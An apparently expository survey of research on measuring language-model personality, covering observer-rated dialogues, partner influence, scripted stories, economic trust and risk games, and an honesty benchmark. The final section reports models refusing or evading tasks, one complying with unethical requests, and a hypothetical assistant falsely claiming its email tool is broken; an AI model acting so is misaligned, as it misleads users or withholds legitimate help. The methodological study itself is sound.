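The observer opens the dialogue and the two take turns. With every message, each agent also states whether it considers the conversation finished, and the dialogue stops when both do. Afterwards the observer receives its own five dialogues with the subject and rates how accurately 50 questionnaire statements describe the subject, from 1 to 5. The subject rates itself on the same statements. Averaging the statements for each trait gives observer n's report on subject s, written f_n(s), and the combined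 rating is the plain mean over N observers:

f_multi(s) = (1/N) Σ f_n(s)

In one example, the subject is Ethan, a 29-year-old who has the lowest possible level of agreeableness. The observer is his mentor Jacob, who asks how to divide a project's resources while looking after the team. Ethan suggests sharing them evenly and apologises for not being much help. When Jacob proposes checking in with the team, Ethan agrees that this sounds reasonable. Ethan's agreeableness score was 2.8 from Jacob's ratings, 3.0 on average across all observers, and 1.7 from his self-report.

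The main experiment had 100 subjects, each with 15 observers (five per type of relationship), and five scenarios per subject-observer pair, which makes 7,500 dialogues. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios and played every subject and observer, at about $2.90 per subject. Huang and Hadfi also ran the procedure with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B, which, like GPT-4o, are now old models.

### Why observers and self-report disagree

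The subjects' self-reports had rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with the assigned levels, while the observers' ratings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.86 on four traits and 0.55 on openness. The self-report figures are less impressive than they look because the adjectives were still in the prompt when the subject filled in the questionnaire, whereas the observers saw only the dialogues. Openness covers qualities such as imagination and curiosity, which may hardly come up in a chat about resources, and human observers also find openness hard to judge.

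On average, observers rated the subjects 0.91 points more agreeable and 0.39 points more conscientious than the subjects rated themselves. Ratings of the other traits differed by no more than 0.2 points. The agreeableness gap is 1.07 standard deviations, whereas a 2019 meta-analysis of people and their close acquaintances found gaps below 0.27 for every trait. The pattern was similar in the other two models and remained after changes to the prompt, including a reversed answer scale.

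Huang and Hadfi suspect that alignment training biases the models' self-reports. Ethan's dialogue suggests a simpler explanation, that the model repeats its instruction in the self-report but plays a disagreeable man too kindly. Overly generous observers could produce the same gap. However, 16 people also read dialogues and filled in the questionnaire, and their agreeableness ratings differed on average by 0.47 points from the observers' and by 1.19 points from the self-reports. So the dialogues do seem friendlier than the assigned personalities. The correlations with human ratings are much less certain. With 16 ratings, the reported correlation of 0.48 between people and observers on openness is compatible with anything from about 0 to 0.8.

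Ethan's friendliness may be a trace of GPT-4o's default behaviour, but the study doesn't measure that behaviour directly, since every subject has an assigned personality. It's unclear how well the observers would rate subjects without one. Telling a level 1 character from a level 6 character is fairly easy, but two helpful assistants from different companies probably differ much less.

The ratings also depended on the observer's relationship to the subject. Observers from work gave higher conscientiousness scores than friends and relatives did, and relatives gave higher agreeableness scores than colleagues did. The subject may behave differently at work, work scenarios may offer more chances to look diligent, or an observer in the role of a colleague may expect diligence. Each observer rated only its own conversations, so the data can't separate these explanations. Having observers in colleague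 roles rate the family dialogues as well would help distinguish them.

### What more observers can't fix

Adding observers improved the match with the assigned levels, but mostly up to a total of five to seven. Conscientiousness rose steeply until the fifth observer, neuroticism settled at around seven, and openness barely improved at all. Huang and Hadfi compare this number to the handful of intimates that people typically have. But ordinary averaging would produce a similar curve. Suppose that an observer's rating consists of the subject's actual conduct t, an error b that all observers share, and an individual error e_n:

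f_n = t + b + e_n

If the observers' individual errors are independent, averaging N ratings divides the typical size of those errors by the square root of N. It falls to 45% of its original size with five observers, 38% with seven and 26% with fifteen, so most of the reduction comes from the first few observers. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared error b.

The 15 observers were all GPT-4o under different names, so if GPT-4o mistakes timid hedging for kindness, the observers playing Ethan's colleagues, friends and relatives will all make that mistake. When researchers compare models, observers might also favour a subject from their own model family. The study doesn't show that either problem occurred, but its design couldn't rule them out.

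Using observers from several developers is an obvious improvement. *Evaluating Personality Traits of Large Language Models Through Scenario-Based Interpretive Benchmarking* (2025), which has not been peer reviewed, describes a simpler test with such a check. The model being tested continues 15 dreams from their opening lines. In one, the dreamer is about to address a large audience, and in another, the dreamer is in a maze of puzzles. A judge model, GPT-4.5, reads all 15 continuations together and rates 15 traits, including resilience, creativity and anxiety, from 1 to 10. Each model writes two sets of dreams, and the judge rates each set twice.

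Seven judges from six developers also scored the dreams independently. GPT-4.5 agreed best with the others, but every pair's scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.94, so the results are unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks. All seven could still make the same mistake of treating a frightening story as evidence of an anxious writer. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.8 for anxiety and the small model Phi-3 only 3.8, perhaps because Gemini is better at writing nightmares.

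A separate problem is that the scores behind the benchmark's overall ranking don't match their stated formula. The "Mental Health Score" is the sum of the ratings on ten good traits, plus 10 minus the rating on each of five bad ones. One evaluation can therefore yield at most 145 points, but the published scores run from 304 to 461.5. Adding up four evaluations doesn't reproduce them either, since the published trait averages would then give about 465 for the top model and 281 for the bottom one.

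### How the partner changes the score

Even a perfect observer would be rating subjects who each had a different conversation. Jacob thanked Ethan for his honesty and called his perspective valuable. A mentor who sneered at the first suggestion might have brought out the disagreeableness described in Ethan's prompt. The rating therefore describes how Ethan behaves with Jacob and only partly reflects Ethan's own traits.

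Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, measured how strongly models influence each other. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first against a copy of themselves and then against a different model. They converted every message into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar content and style lie close together. Let s_A be the point where model A ends up when it debates itself, s_B the same for model B, and m the point where A ends up when it debates B. The pull of B on A is

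α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A pull of 0 means that A moved no closer to B's usual endpoint along the line between the two, and a pull of 1 means that it moved the full distance. Averaged over its partners, GPT-4.1 nano had a pull of 0.67, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.27. The models also moved a good deal in directions unrelated to their partner's usual endpoint, so a blend of two styles doesn't fully describe a mixed debate.

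A judge model also scored the debates for traits. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and other models did so more when debating Haiku than when debating copies of themselves. Debating GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 made models more flattering. A researcher who tested one model for flattery against Haiku and another against GPT-4o mini could easily mistake a difference between the partners for a difference between the tested models.

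User messages can change some traits more than others. In the simulated conversations of *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), messages designed to elicit empathy raised an assistant's empathy score by 0.66, while messages designed to elicit sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06.

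The effect can also outlast the conversation. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) compares trait scores before and after a game with other agents, all of which had the same default persona. After the game, Llama 3.3 70B scored lower on five of six prosocial traits, while gpt-oss-120b scored higher on four of six. The order of tests in one long conversation may therefore affect the resulting profiles.

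### Fixed partners and fixed lines

The simplest remedy is to give every tested model the same partner with the same instructions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses a partner instructed to listen empathetically, reply in one to three sentences, ask open-ended questions and never bring up its own stories. This prevents one model from being paired with a kind mentor and another with a rude one. But the partner still responds to what the model writes, so two conversations can soon be about different things.

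In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested whether this remaining freedom matters. Five models played students with different levels of ADHD-related behaviour, such as inattention, in nine-turn conversations. In the unscripted version, Gemini 3.1 Pro played a friend who listened neutrally and asked follow-up questions about the school day. In the scripted version, the student received nine prepared messages about lectures, group work and homework, including follow-ups such as "What do you mean by that?" The model playing the student wrote its own replies in both versions.

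Three judge models, whose ratings had closely matched those of five psychologists on a sample of 20 texts, scored each third of the conversation on a scale from 0 to 36. For the students with the strongest ADHD-related behaviour, the ratings fell by 4.0 points from the first third to the last in unscripted conversations, but by only 0.1 in scripted ones. The judges also agreed with each other more closely on scripted conversations (0.87 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). The models' self-reports hardly changed in either version, so the decline would not have shown up in a questionnaire.

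Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the unscripted chats may have drifted to topics where inattention doesn't show, and a judge can't give a high score for behaviour that had no occasion to appear. This leaves it unclear whether the models forgot their characters and the script reminded them. The same caution applies to any claim that a model becomes more honest or less patient over a conversation, unless the later turns test the trait as hard as the earlier ones. A script gives the behaviour equal opportunities to appear throughout, but it also keeps prompting the behaviour it is meant to measure and makes the conversation less natural.

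Researchers can go further and fix the subject's earlier replies too. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) describes a procedure that generates a long dialogue once and places its first few rounds before every test question. If several models received the same opening rounds, differences in their answers could not come from differences in the earlier conversation. But most of the models would be continuing from replies they would not have written.

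A fixed script also removes much of the intended benefit of interaction. A plumber with prepared lines might thank Nadia for her honesty even if she has just denied receiving the invoice. Avoiding this requires a script with a different continuation for each thing Nadia might say.

### SocialEval's branching stories

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had screenwriters write 153 such scripts by hand for *SOCIALEVAL*, at about 12 hours each. The tested model plays a protagonist with a goal. At each turning point it chooses between prepared lines, usually two, and the choice determines the next episode. A story has on average 6.5 episodes and 9.5 possible plot lines, but typically only one or two endings in which the protagonist reaches the goal. Models that make the same choices get the same reactions.

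In one story, bullies corner a schoolboy, Ming Qin, in a toilet and demand his money. If he hands it over and begs them to let him go, he escapes for the moment and can look for help. If he threatens to call a teacher, they beat him and take the money anyway. Later he can confide in a teacher he trusts or ask his father to let him move away. Moving away avoids the conflict but does not achieve the story's goal.

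Zhou and colleagues classify the stories by how far the protagonist pursues their own interest and how far they care about the interests of others, each set at 1, 0 or −1. Altruism is (−1, 1), a sacrifice for someone else's benefit. The test uses seven of the nine combinations, grouped as prosocial, proself and antisocial. These labels describe the situation and the goal that the script gives the protagonist, not what the model chooses.

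The table compares 20 graduate students with DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, on the English version. The column on successful endings shows the average number of successful endings divided by the average number of plot lines, a rough guide to how easily a player could succeed by luck.

| Type of story | Own interest, others' interest | Stories | Successful endings | Students reach goal | DeepSeek-R1 reaches goal |
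|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (prosocial) | 1, 1 | 25 | 13% | 60% | 57% |
| Negotiation (prosocial) | 1, 0 | 29 | 15% | 55% | 53% |
| Assistance (prosocial) | 0, 1 | 26 | 16% | 55% | 53% |
| Altruism (prosocial) | −1, 1 | 26 | 8% | 70% | 51% |
| Competition (proself) | 1, −1 | 27 | 17% | 40% | 31% |
| Induction (antisocial) | 0, −1 | 10 | 14% | 60% | 25% |
| Conflict (antisocial) | −1, −1 | 10 | 16% | 40% | 29% |

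DeepSeek-R1 did much worse in stories where the goal came at other people's expense, although these stories end successfully at least as often as most other types. The students' results varied less consistently with the type of story. The students told the researchers that they could adapt to any character they were given. Their figures are rough because each student played only 14 stories.

To find out whether the models were unwilling or unskilled, Zhou and colleagues labelled every prepared line as positive, neutral or negative in its feelings, thoughts and actions. They looked at stories in which people succeeded, a model failed and the two had chosen differently. Llama 3.1 70B picked the positive line in 65% of these choices and GPT-4o in 59%, compared with 38% for people. Selecting failed stories could exaggerate the difference, but the researchers report similar results across all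 stories. They conclude that models prefer positive behaviour even when it keeps them from reaching the goal. This conclusion fits the weaker models better than the strongest, as DeepSeek-R1 picked the positive line 39% of the time, almost the same rate as people.

People reached the goal more often in altruism stories than in any other kind, but DeepSeek-R1 trailed them by 19 points (18 in the Chinese version), a far larger gap than in the other prosocial stories. This is surprising for a model that supposedly prefers prosocial behaviour. Altruism stories do have the most plot lines and the smallest share of successful endings, so a player who chooses badly has more ways to fail. The model may have failed because it protected its own character's interests or because it chose a kind but useless line. The published scores don't separate these two causes, so they can't measure altruism. Measuring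 it would require counting how often the protagonist accepts a loss for another person's sake.

The prepared lines also limit what a model can do. When the researchers asked models to write the protagonist's next line themselves, the line resembled one of the options in 67% of cases in Chinese and 60% in English. When it did, the models had picked that option about 80% of the time. So the choices are a reasonable guide to what a model would write, but in at least a third of cases the model would have written something the script has no branch for.

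## Trust, altruism and risk measured by amounts of money

Economists measure what people will give up for someone else with games in which players can give money away. Two players follow fixed rules and the researcher records an amount, so nobody has to interpret a conversation or script a reply to every move. Researchers have run these games with people for decades, so a model's results can be compared with human ones.

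### The trust game and the dictator game

The *trust game* has a sender and a receiver. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which both start with 12 points and the sender can give 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them. The experimenter triples the gift, and the receiver returns as many points as they like. Suppose Nadia sends the plumber 8 points. He gets 24, which brings him to 36. If he returns 16, both finish with 20 points, but if he returns nothing, she finishes with 4 and he with 36.

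The share the sender gives, here 8/12 or 0.67, measures trust, and the share the receiver returns, here 16/36 or 0.44, measures trustworthiness. In theory, a receiver who cared only about points would return nothing in a single round, and an equally selfish sender who expected this would send nothing.

A player may also send money for reasons other than trust. Nadia might send 8 points because she expects a fair return, because she doesn't mind a gamble, or because she is happy for the plumber to have them. Only the last of these motives applies in the *dictator game*, where one player divides a sum, say $100, and the other has to accept the split. The giver gets nothing back, so researchers read a gift of, say, $30 as altruism. If a model plays both games for similar stakes, its gift as dictator roughly shows how much it would have sent without expecting a return.

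*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a theory in which an equal split in the dictator game is a social norm. Giving less causes psychological discomfort, which grows with the distance from the norm and with the player's tendency to follow rules. A model that gives $50 may therefore be applying a rule about equal shares rather than showing altruism.

### Three chatbots with 12 points

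Ou and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (which Google later renamed Gemini) on their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe models that are now very old. The chatbots played three versions of the trust game:

- The one-shot game has a single round.
- The repeated game has six rounds with the same partner.
- The probabilistic repeated game also has up to six rounds, but a die roll after each round ends it early if a six comes up. It lasts four rounds on average.

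Each chatbot played against itself, first without a persona, then as a selfish player and as an unselfish one. The researchers explained the rules, checked that the chatbot understood them, and corrected mistakes with examples. For each chatbot and persona, they collected roughly 600 to 700 one-shot games and 330 to 500 games of each longer version.

The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 82 women, who played the one-shot and repeated games but not the version with the die. They had also divided 50 units in a dictator game. Ou and colleagues compared the selfish personas with women who had given less than 5 units and the unselfish personas with those who had given at least 15. Each of these groups of women was about 30% of the sample.

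The table shows the average percentages that players sent and returned, using only the first round of the repeated game. Some entries are calculated from the percentage differences that Ou and colleagues report between chatbots and people.

| Game and player | Default: sent | Default: returned | Selfish: sent | Selfish: returned | Unselfish: sent | Unselfish: returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
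| One-shot, people | about 50 | 17 | 49 | 18 | 66 | 20 |
| One-shot, ChatGPT-4 | about 50 | 32 | 23 | 7 | 73 | 50 |
| One-shot, Claude | about 50 | 23 | 20 | 0 | 87 | 38 |
| One-shot, Bard | about 50 | 27 | 49 | 17 | 66 | 37 |
| Repeated, people | over 60 | 34 | 52 | 28 | about 75 | 37 |
| Repeated, ChatGPT-4 | about 50 | 51 | 35 | 19 | about 75 | 53 |
| Repeated, Claude | over 60 | 21 | 66 | 0 | about 75 | 29 |
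| Repeated, Bard | about 50 | 17 | 52 | 9 | 56 | 32 |

By default, the chatbots matched people best in the one-shot sender's move, where everyone gave about half. As receivers, they were more generous than people. People returned 17%, so a sender who gave 8 points would get back about 6 and lose points, whereas ChatGPT-4 returned 32%, which would give the sender between 11 and 12. In the repeated game, only Claude resembled people as a sender, and no chatbot did as a receiver. The chatbots also matched people only on average, since human amounts varied about twice as much as those of any one chatbot.

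The chatbots behaved least consistently when the game or their partner's behaviour changed. People sent and returned more when they expected six rounds. Claude did too by default, but not in the version with the die. As a selfish sender, Claude sent 20% in the one-shot game, 66% in the repeated game and 18% in the version with the die, although the repeated game and the die version are nearly the same.

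People also responded to each other. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, the human sender gave about 14 points more in the next round, and when a sender gave 10 points more, the human receiver returned about 3 points more. In the same situations, Claude by default gave about 2 points less as a sender and returned only 1 point more as a receiver. Bard's small positive response as a receiver turned negative in the version with the die. Personas made ChatGPT-4 more consistent, and with an unselfish persona it came close to the human response as a receiver in the version with the die.

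Ou and colleagues conclude that the occasional adaptation they saw by default was probably random, but their procedure made adaptation hard to detect. In answer to a single request, a chatbot wrote both players' moves for 30 one-shot games or five longer ones. The games in one answer were not independent, so small differences can look more certain than they are. The amounts also changed little from round to round, so each player had little to respond to. A partner that switched from generous to stingy halfway through would be a better test.

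Changing the persona shifted the amounts 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the chatbot. Even a persona that doesn't mention generosity may affect the amount sent. Ou and colleagues cite an earlier study by Xie and colleagues, who had GPT-4 play 53 characters with names, genders and other personal details. GPT-4 sent a median of 70%, close to what ChatGPT-4 sent as an unselfish player and well above what ChatGPT-4 sent by default.

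### What a model expects of a persona and what the persona does

A model can also predict how a type of character will play. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compares these predictions with the model's later behaviour, using Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model ranked the levels of an attribute, such as age groups, from most to least trusting. It then played 50 characters, each a sender who had $10 and chose how much to send. The researchers ranked the same groups by the average amount sent and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of −1 means that the order was reversed.

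They asked for the predictions in three ways: as a ranking by trust in general, as the same ranking after an explanation of the game, and as an estimate of the dollars each group would send. The median correlation over nine attributes ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the question, and explaining the game did not improve the predictions. All three models ranked the levels of openness correctly every time. Every correlation for education was negative, between −0.10 and −0.60.

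Estimates in dollars also exaggerated how much the attributes mattered. The models' predictions of how much of the variation in amounts openness would explain were off by 54 to 56 percentage points. The correlations for individual attributes are less informative. An attribute with two levels, such as US citizenship, can only produce a correlation of 1 or −1, and the sign is down to chance if the attribute barely affects the amounts.

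Mannekote and colleagues then put a model's own ranking into the prompt before it played. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the 8B version, but fell from 0.40 to about 0 for Gemma. When they supplied an altered ranking instead, the characters' behaviour followed it poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.40, so a researcher who tells a model that older characters are more trusting can't rely on it to play them that way.

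In a second experiment, the model forecast the amounts that one character would send over six rounds. The receiver returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5 each round, or everything it had if that was less. Although the model had this information, its forecasts mostly got worse for later rounds. Uncertainty about the receiver's behaviour can't explain these errors, so a forecast is a poor substitute for running the scenario. These results concern assigned characters and don't show whether a model can predict its default behaviour.

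### Turning a trait up and down in the dictator game

If a persona changes the amount so much, the amount should also vary with the strength of the persona's trait. Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interpolative Decoding* with traits from HEXACO, a personality model that adds honesty-humility to the Big Five. For each trait, they described one person who was very high on it and one who was very low. The language model had to divide $100 worth of rewards with a co-worker and give its reasons along with the amount.

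A model writes text by calculating, for each possible next token t (a word or part of a word), how likely it is to follow. Yeh and colleagues ran this calculation once with the high description (A) and once with the low one (B), and combined the results:

P′(t) = softmax(P_A(t) + λ(P_A(t) − P_B(t)))

Softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. The number λ sets the trait level. A value of 0 gives the high description alone, and larger values exaggerate whatever distinguishes it from the low one. The researchers used seven values, from −30 to +30 in steps of 10, and shuffled the sentences of each description for variation.

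The correlation between the trait setting λ and the amount given to the co-worker was 0.74 for honesty-humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality. The order is the same in studies of people, where honesty-humility predicts giving best and emotionality is unrelated to it. A correlation of 0.74 means that the honesty-humility setting accounts for about 55% of the variation in the gifts.

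The experiment mostly compares exaggerated characters instead of the moderate ones the method is meant to produce, which weakens the result. In the published formula, the low description alone corresponds to λ = −1, so six of the seven settings lie outside the range between the two descriptions. The high honesty-humility description also weakens the result, because it mentions never taking advantage of others and having no interest in a lavish lifestyle, which is close to an instruction about the $100. The correlation is good evidence that a model can turn such a description into a matching amount, but not of how the model behaves by default.

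*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate prompts for a model's default behavior and for assigned personas. The default prompt calls the model just "a decision maker" who has to divide $100 with another player. Two other prompts assign a persona by adding "generous" or "selfish" before "decision maker".

### Estimating a risk parameter

Risk tolerance is harder to infer from a single amount, because a bold choice may reflect a liking for risk or a belief that the danger is small. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by analysing many choices. The paper mainly studies how pairs of agents decide together, but each agent first plays 120 rounds alone.

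The agent looks for food at one of nine locations. Location x is worth x² points, so the rewards rise from 1 to 81. A predator waits at the far end and attacks more often at higher locations, and an attack costs 10 points. The agent knows the rewards and the loss but has to learn the odds of an attack from experience. The analysis keeps a running estimate V(x) of the chance that location x is safe, which rises after a safe visit and falls after an attack. The value of a location is then

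Q(x) = V(x) · (x²)^θ − (1 − V(x)) · 10^θ

where θ is the risk parameter. At θ = 1, the formula gives the average number of points, and the agent is neutral to risk. Below 1, large rewards count for less than their face value and the agent is cautious. Above 1, the agent seeks risk.

Suppose an agent thinks location 3 is safe 90% of the time and location 6 only 50%. At θ = 1, location 3 is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 7.1 and location 6 is worth 0.5 × 36 − 0.5 × 10 = 13, so the neutral agent goes to 6. At θ = 0.5, the formula uses the square roots of the rewards and losses, so the values become 2.4 and 1.4 and the agent prefers location 3. At θ = 0, every reward and loss counts the same, so the choice depends only on how likely each location is to be safe.

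The analysis assumes that agents usually choose the more valuable location. Okada and colleagues tried many combinations of θ and two learning parameters, and kept the combination that made the agent's actual choices most probable. They allowed θ to range from 0 to 1.5.

In 100 runs without a persona, Llama 3.3 70B had an average θ of 0.65, compared with 0.74 for 764 people. Both were cautious, the model slightly more than the people. The researchers then wrote eight short persona texts, none of which mentions food or predators, to make agents bolder or more timid, and tested each text on 50 agents.

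| Gist of the persona text | Average θ |
|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; choose the sure option | 0.00 |
| Taking risks is mostly unwise; lean towards safety | 0.00 |
| The highest average payoff is best; weigh gains and losses evenly | 0.33 |
| Accept a fair risk if the reward justifies it | 0.57 |
| Give risk and safety about equal weight | 0.70 |
| Taking risks is mostly worthwhile; lean towards the bolder option | 1.40 |
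| Moderate risks are mostly worthwhile; lean towards the bolder option | 1.43 |
| Risks for a larger reward are worthwhile; choose the bold option | 1.46 |

Okada and colleagues dropped the first two texts as "behaviorally inert", which is misleading because the texts had an extreme effect that left no variation to analyse. Every agent with either text stayed at location 1 in every round, for a reward of one point, whereas agents without a persona chose location 4.3 on average in the second half of the solo rounds.

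The other texts show that a persona's label can be unreliable. The researchers kept the third text as their "averse" persona, but someone who followed it literally would be risk-neutral, with a θ of 1. In practice, it made the model more cautious than its default. No text produced a θ between 0.70 and 1.40, so no persona on the ladder is actually risk-neutral. The three boldest texts produced values close to the upper limit of 1.5, which may hide differences between them.

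Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) estimated risk tolerance from amounts of money in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*. They asked each model for the smallest guaranteed sum it would accept instead of a gamble. A 90% chance of $100 is worth $90 on average, so $90 is the risk-neutral answer and $81 is a cautious one. They used the answers to 56 gambles to estimate an exponent for gains, which works much like θ. An answer of $81 corresponds to an exponent of 0.5 if the model takes the probabilities at face value.

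By default, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two Gemini 1.5 models were close to risk-neutral. The researchers then gave the models personas with different levels of openness, a trait associated in people with taking more risks for gains. The exponent rose with openness in GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.52) and Claude 3 Sonnet (0.41), but fell in Gemini 1.5 Pro (−0.33) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.51).

### Is the amount recalled or calculated?

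The main objection to these measures is that the games are famous. The trust game dates from 1995, and models' training data probably includes many summaries of how people play it. A model could send half its points to match those summaries, without any general tendency to trust. It could also calculate the best move. A model that values a 90% chance of $100 by multiplying 0.9 by $100 will answer $90 and appear risk-neutral, but it might still warn a user against every investment.

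In the one-shot trust game, the chatbots sent half by default, although the selfish best move is to send nothing. Calculation doesn't explain this result. Recall explains it rather well, but is less convincing as an explanation for the amounts they returned, which were well above the human figures.

Changing the numbers is the simplest way to test for recall. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varies the dictator's sum from $5 to $15 in whole dollars and words the instructions in several ways. This guards against a memorised amount but not a memorised rule such as giving half, which is as easy to apply to $14 as to $10. The odd sums are more useful because a dictator with $7 has to decide who gets the extra dollar. Hartley and colleagues avoided a classic set of gambles with published human answers and chose others for which they knew of none, though they acknowledge that such answers may exist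 online. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) uses neutral rewordings of the dictator game and reports that models tend to be sensitive to slight changes in the prompt. This sensitivity is evidence against a fixed, memorised answer, but equally against a stable level of altruism.

Putting a familiar game in a new story makes it harder for a model to recognise, but the story may also change the model's decision. Okada and colleagues' foraging task also leaves the odds out of the prompt, so the model needs some experience before it can work out the best location. The human results appeared in 2026, after the release of Llama 3.3, so they are very unlikely to be in its training data. The model's default θ of 0.65 is therefore better evidence of caution than an answer to a textbook gamble would be, at least for this one model and task.

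Repeated play is a harder test because the model has to respond to what happened in earlier rounds. In a public-goods game, players pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, and people usually contribute less as the rounds go on. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that seven of eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less. The models resembled people mainly in their opening behaviour. This fits the idea that they recall a typical first move, but textbooks also describe the decline, so a model that simply reproduced the literature should have shown it.

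The paired rounds in Okada and colleagues' experiment gave a similar result, this time for agents with personas. The two partners chose separately and ended up at the midpoint. Like people, cautious and bold agents moved towards each other. People also adjusted to their partner's last move, but the agents showed no detectable sign of this.

*Social Priors* (2026) provides another check by using a $10 trust game to compare models trained to be prosocial with models trained to be antisocial. Both kinds were presumably trained on the same economics texts, so recall alone can't explain a difference between them. With no record of the partner's past behaviour, the prosocial models expected more money back than the antisocial models did, and sent more. After ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, the antisocial models sent $7.3 to an unspecified person but $3.7 to someone described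 as using an AI assistant, while the prosocial models sent about $8.6 to both.

Ordinary models can also respond differently to different partners. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), the trustworthiness GPT-4.1 showed in the game varied with the other player's described identity.

Some of the results in *Social Priors* are hard to explain by a simple trait of trust. After three exchanges with an exploitative partner, both the prosocial and the antisocial models sent nothing, but after ten, the prosocial models sent $4.3 again. With no record of earlier exchanges, even the antisocial models sent more than the original model, although their questionnaire answers expressed less trust.

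## Dilemmas that set honesty against a request

The money games don't test honesty, because a player who sends 8 points in a trust game hasn't told anyone anything. To test it, a researcher needs a situation in which a lie would be useful. For an AI assistant, that situation usually arises when a user asks for something that requires a lie.

Benedict Brady's *Philosophy Bench* (2026) presents models with 100 everyday dilemmas, some of them about honesty. The Decoder's article on the benchmark, *Same prompt, different morals*, describes two of the others. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In the other, a doctor tries to get a minor into a cancer study by bypassing the protocol. Brady tests whether a model leans towards *deontology*, the view that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results, or towards *consequentialism*, which judges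 acts by their outcomes. Because honesty is only one of several duties in the dilemmas, a model's overall lean does not measure its honesty.

### From a request to a score

The model works in a simulated setting with mock tools, so it can act as well as give advice. For each scenario, Brady wrote three to five descriptions of possible responses, which he calls clusters. A cluster scores −1 if its responses follow the duty, +1 if they follow the outcome and 0 if they compromise. A separate flag, "botched", marks refusals and evasions. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) classify each response by majority vote.

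Nadia's invoice can serve as a made-up example in this format. The plumber has noticed the missing zero and sent a corrected invoice for 180 euros. Nadia gets paid in two weeks, and paying now would cost her an overdraft fee. She tells an assistant with access to her email to write that the new invoice never arrived. The lie would save her the fee and cost the plumber only a short wait, so there is a case for it on outcomes alone. The clusters might look like this:

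| What the model does | Score | Botched |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the false message | +1 | no |
| Asks for two more weeks and leaves open whether the invoice arrived | 0 | no |
| Declines to write the lie and offers to ask the plumber openly for more time | −1 | no |
| Replies only that it can't help | none | yes |

If two of the three judges choose the third row, the model scores −1 for this scenario. Brady then calculates the model's average score, its botch rate and a combination of the two:

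weighted lean = average score × (1 − botch rate)

The weighting is meant to correct for models that look principled only because they refuse the hard cases. Suppose one model botches 10% of the scenarios and averages −0.40, while another botches 50% and averages −0.60. The second looks more dutiful on the unweighted average, but its weighted lean is −0.30, compared with −0.36 for the first.

If the average leaves out botched responses, this formula gives the same result as counting each one as 0. A flat refusal then has the same effect on the weighted lean as a compromise. That is reasonable for a measure of moral outlook but awkward for a measure of honesty, because a model that refuses to write Nadia's message hasn't misled anyone.

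### What the models did

Claude models from the 4.5 generation onwards were the most deontological in the test. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that would have broken a duty. Claude differed most from the other models on honesty, where it tended to refuse a task outright rather than break a norm. This is roughly what its developer, Anthropic, intends, since its constitution for Claude calls for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in ordinary human ethics.

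xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models. It carried out requests that other models refused, with little reasoning about whether the requests were right. OpenAI's GPT-5 family had the lowest error rate (12.8%). These models rarely used moral language in their reasoning and relied heavily on what the user wanted.

These results can't be used to rank the models, because the 24% is a rate of compliance and the 12.8% is a rate of errors. The Decoder doesn't define an error, but the 12.8% is probably Brady's botch rate. If so, the GPT-5 models refused or evaded about one scenario in eight, which doesn't mean they decided well in the rest. The 24% is also fairly imprecise. Even if all 100 scenarios contained a request to break a duty, another 100 similar scenarios could easily have given a result 8 points higher or lower.

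Brady also tested how easily instructions in the system prompt, the text that a company places ahead of the user's messages, could push the models towards duties or towards outcomes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most, and it refused more often after either kind of instruction. Its default behaviour is therefore a weaker guide to what it will do in a product whose maker has added moral instructions. In all the model families, pushing towards duties had a stronger effect than pushing towards outcomes. Perhaps models trained to be careful become stricter more readily than looser, but the models may also have had more room to move towards duties.

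Brady has published detailed results only for Opus 4.7 and asks readers to contact him for the rest, so readers can't check the comparison between companies from the public files alone. The companies have since released newer models.

### Lying, refusing and obeying

A model that doesn't send Nadia's false message may be honest, unhelpful or disobedient, and a single score can easily mix these up. The table shows them separately for four possible responses.

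| Response to Nadia | Tells a lie | Helps her get more time | Does as told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the false message | yes | yes | yes |
| Explains that it won't lie and offers an honest request for more time | no | yes | no |
| Replies only that it can't help | no | no | no |
| Claims that the email tool is broken | yes, to Nadia | no | no |

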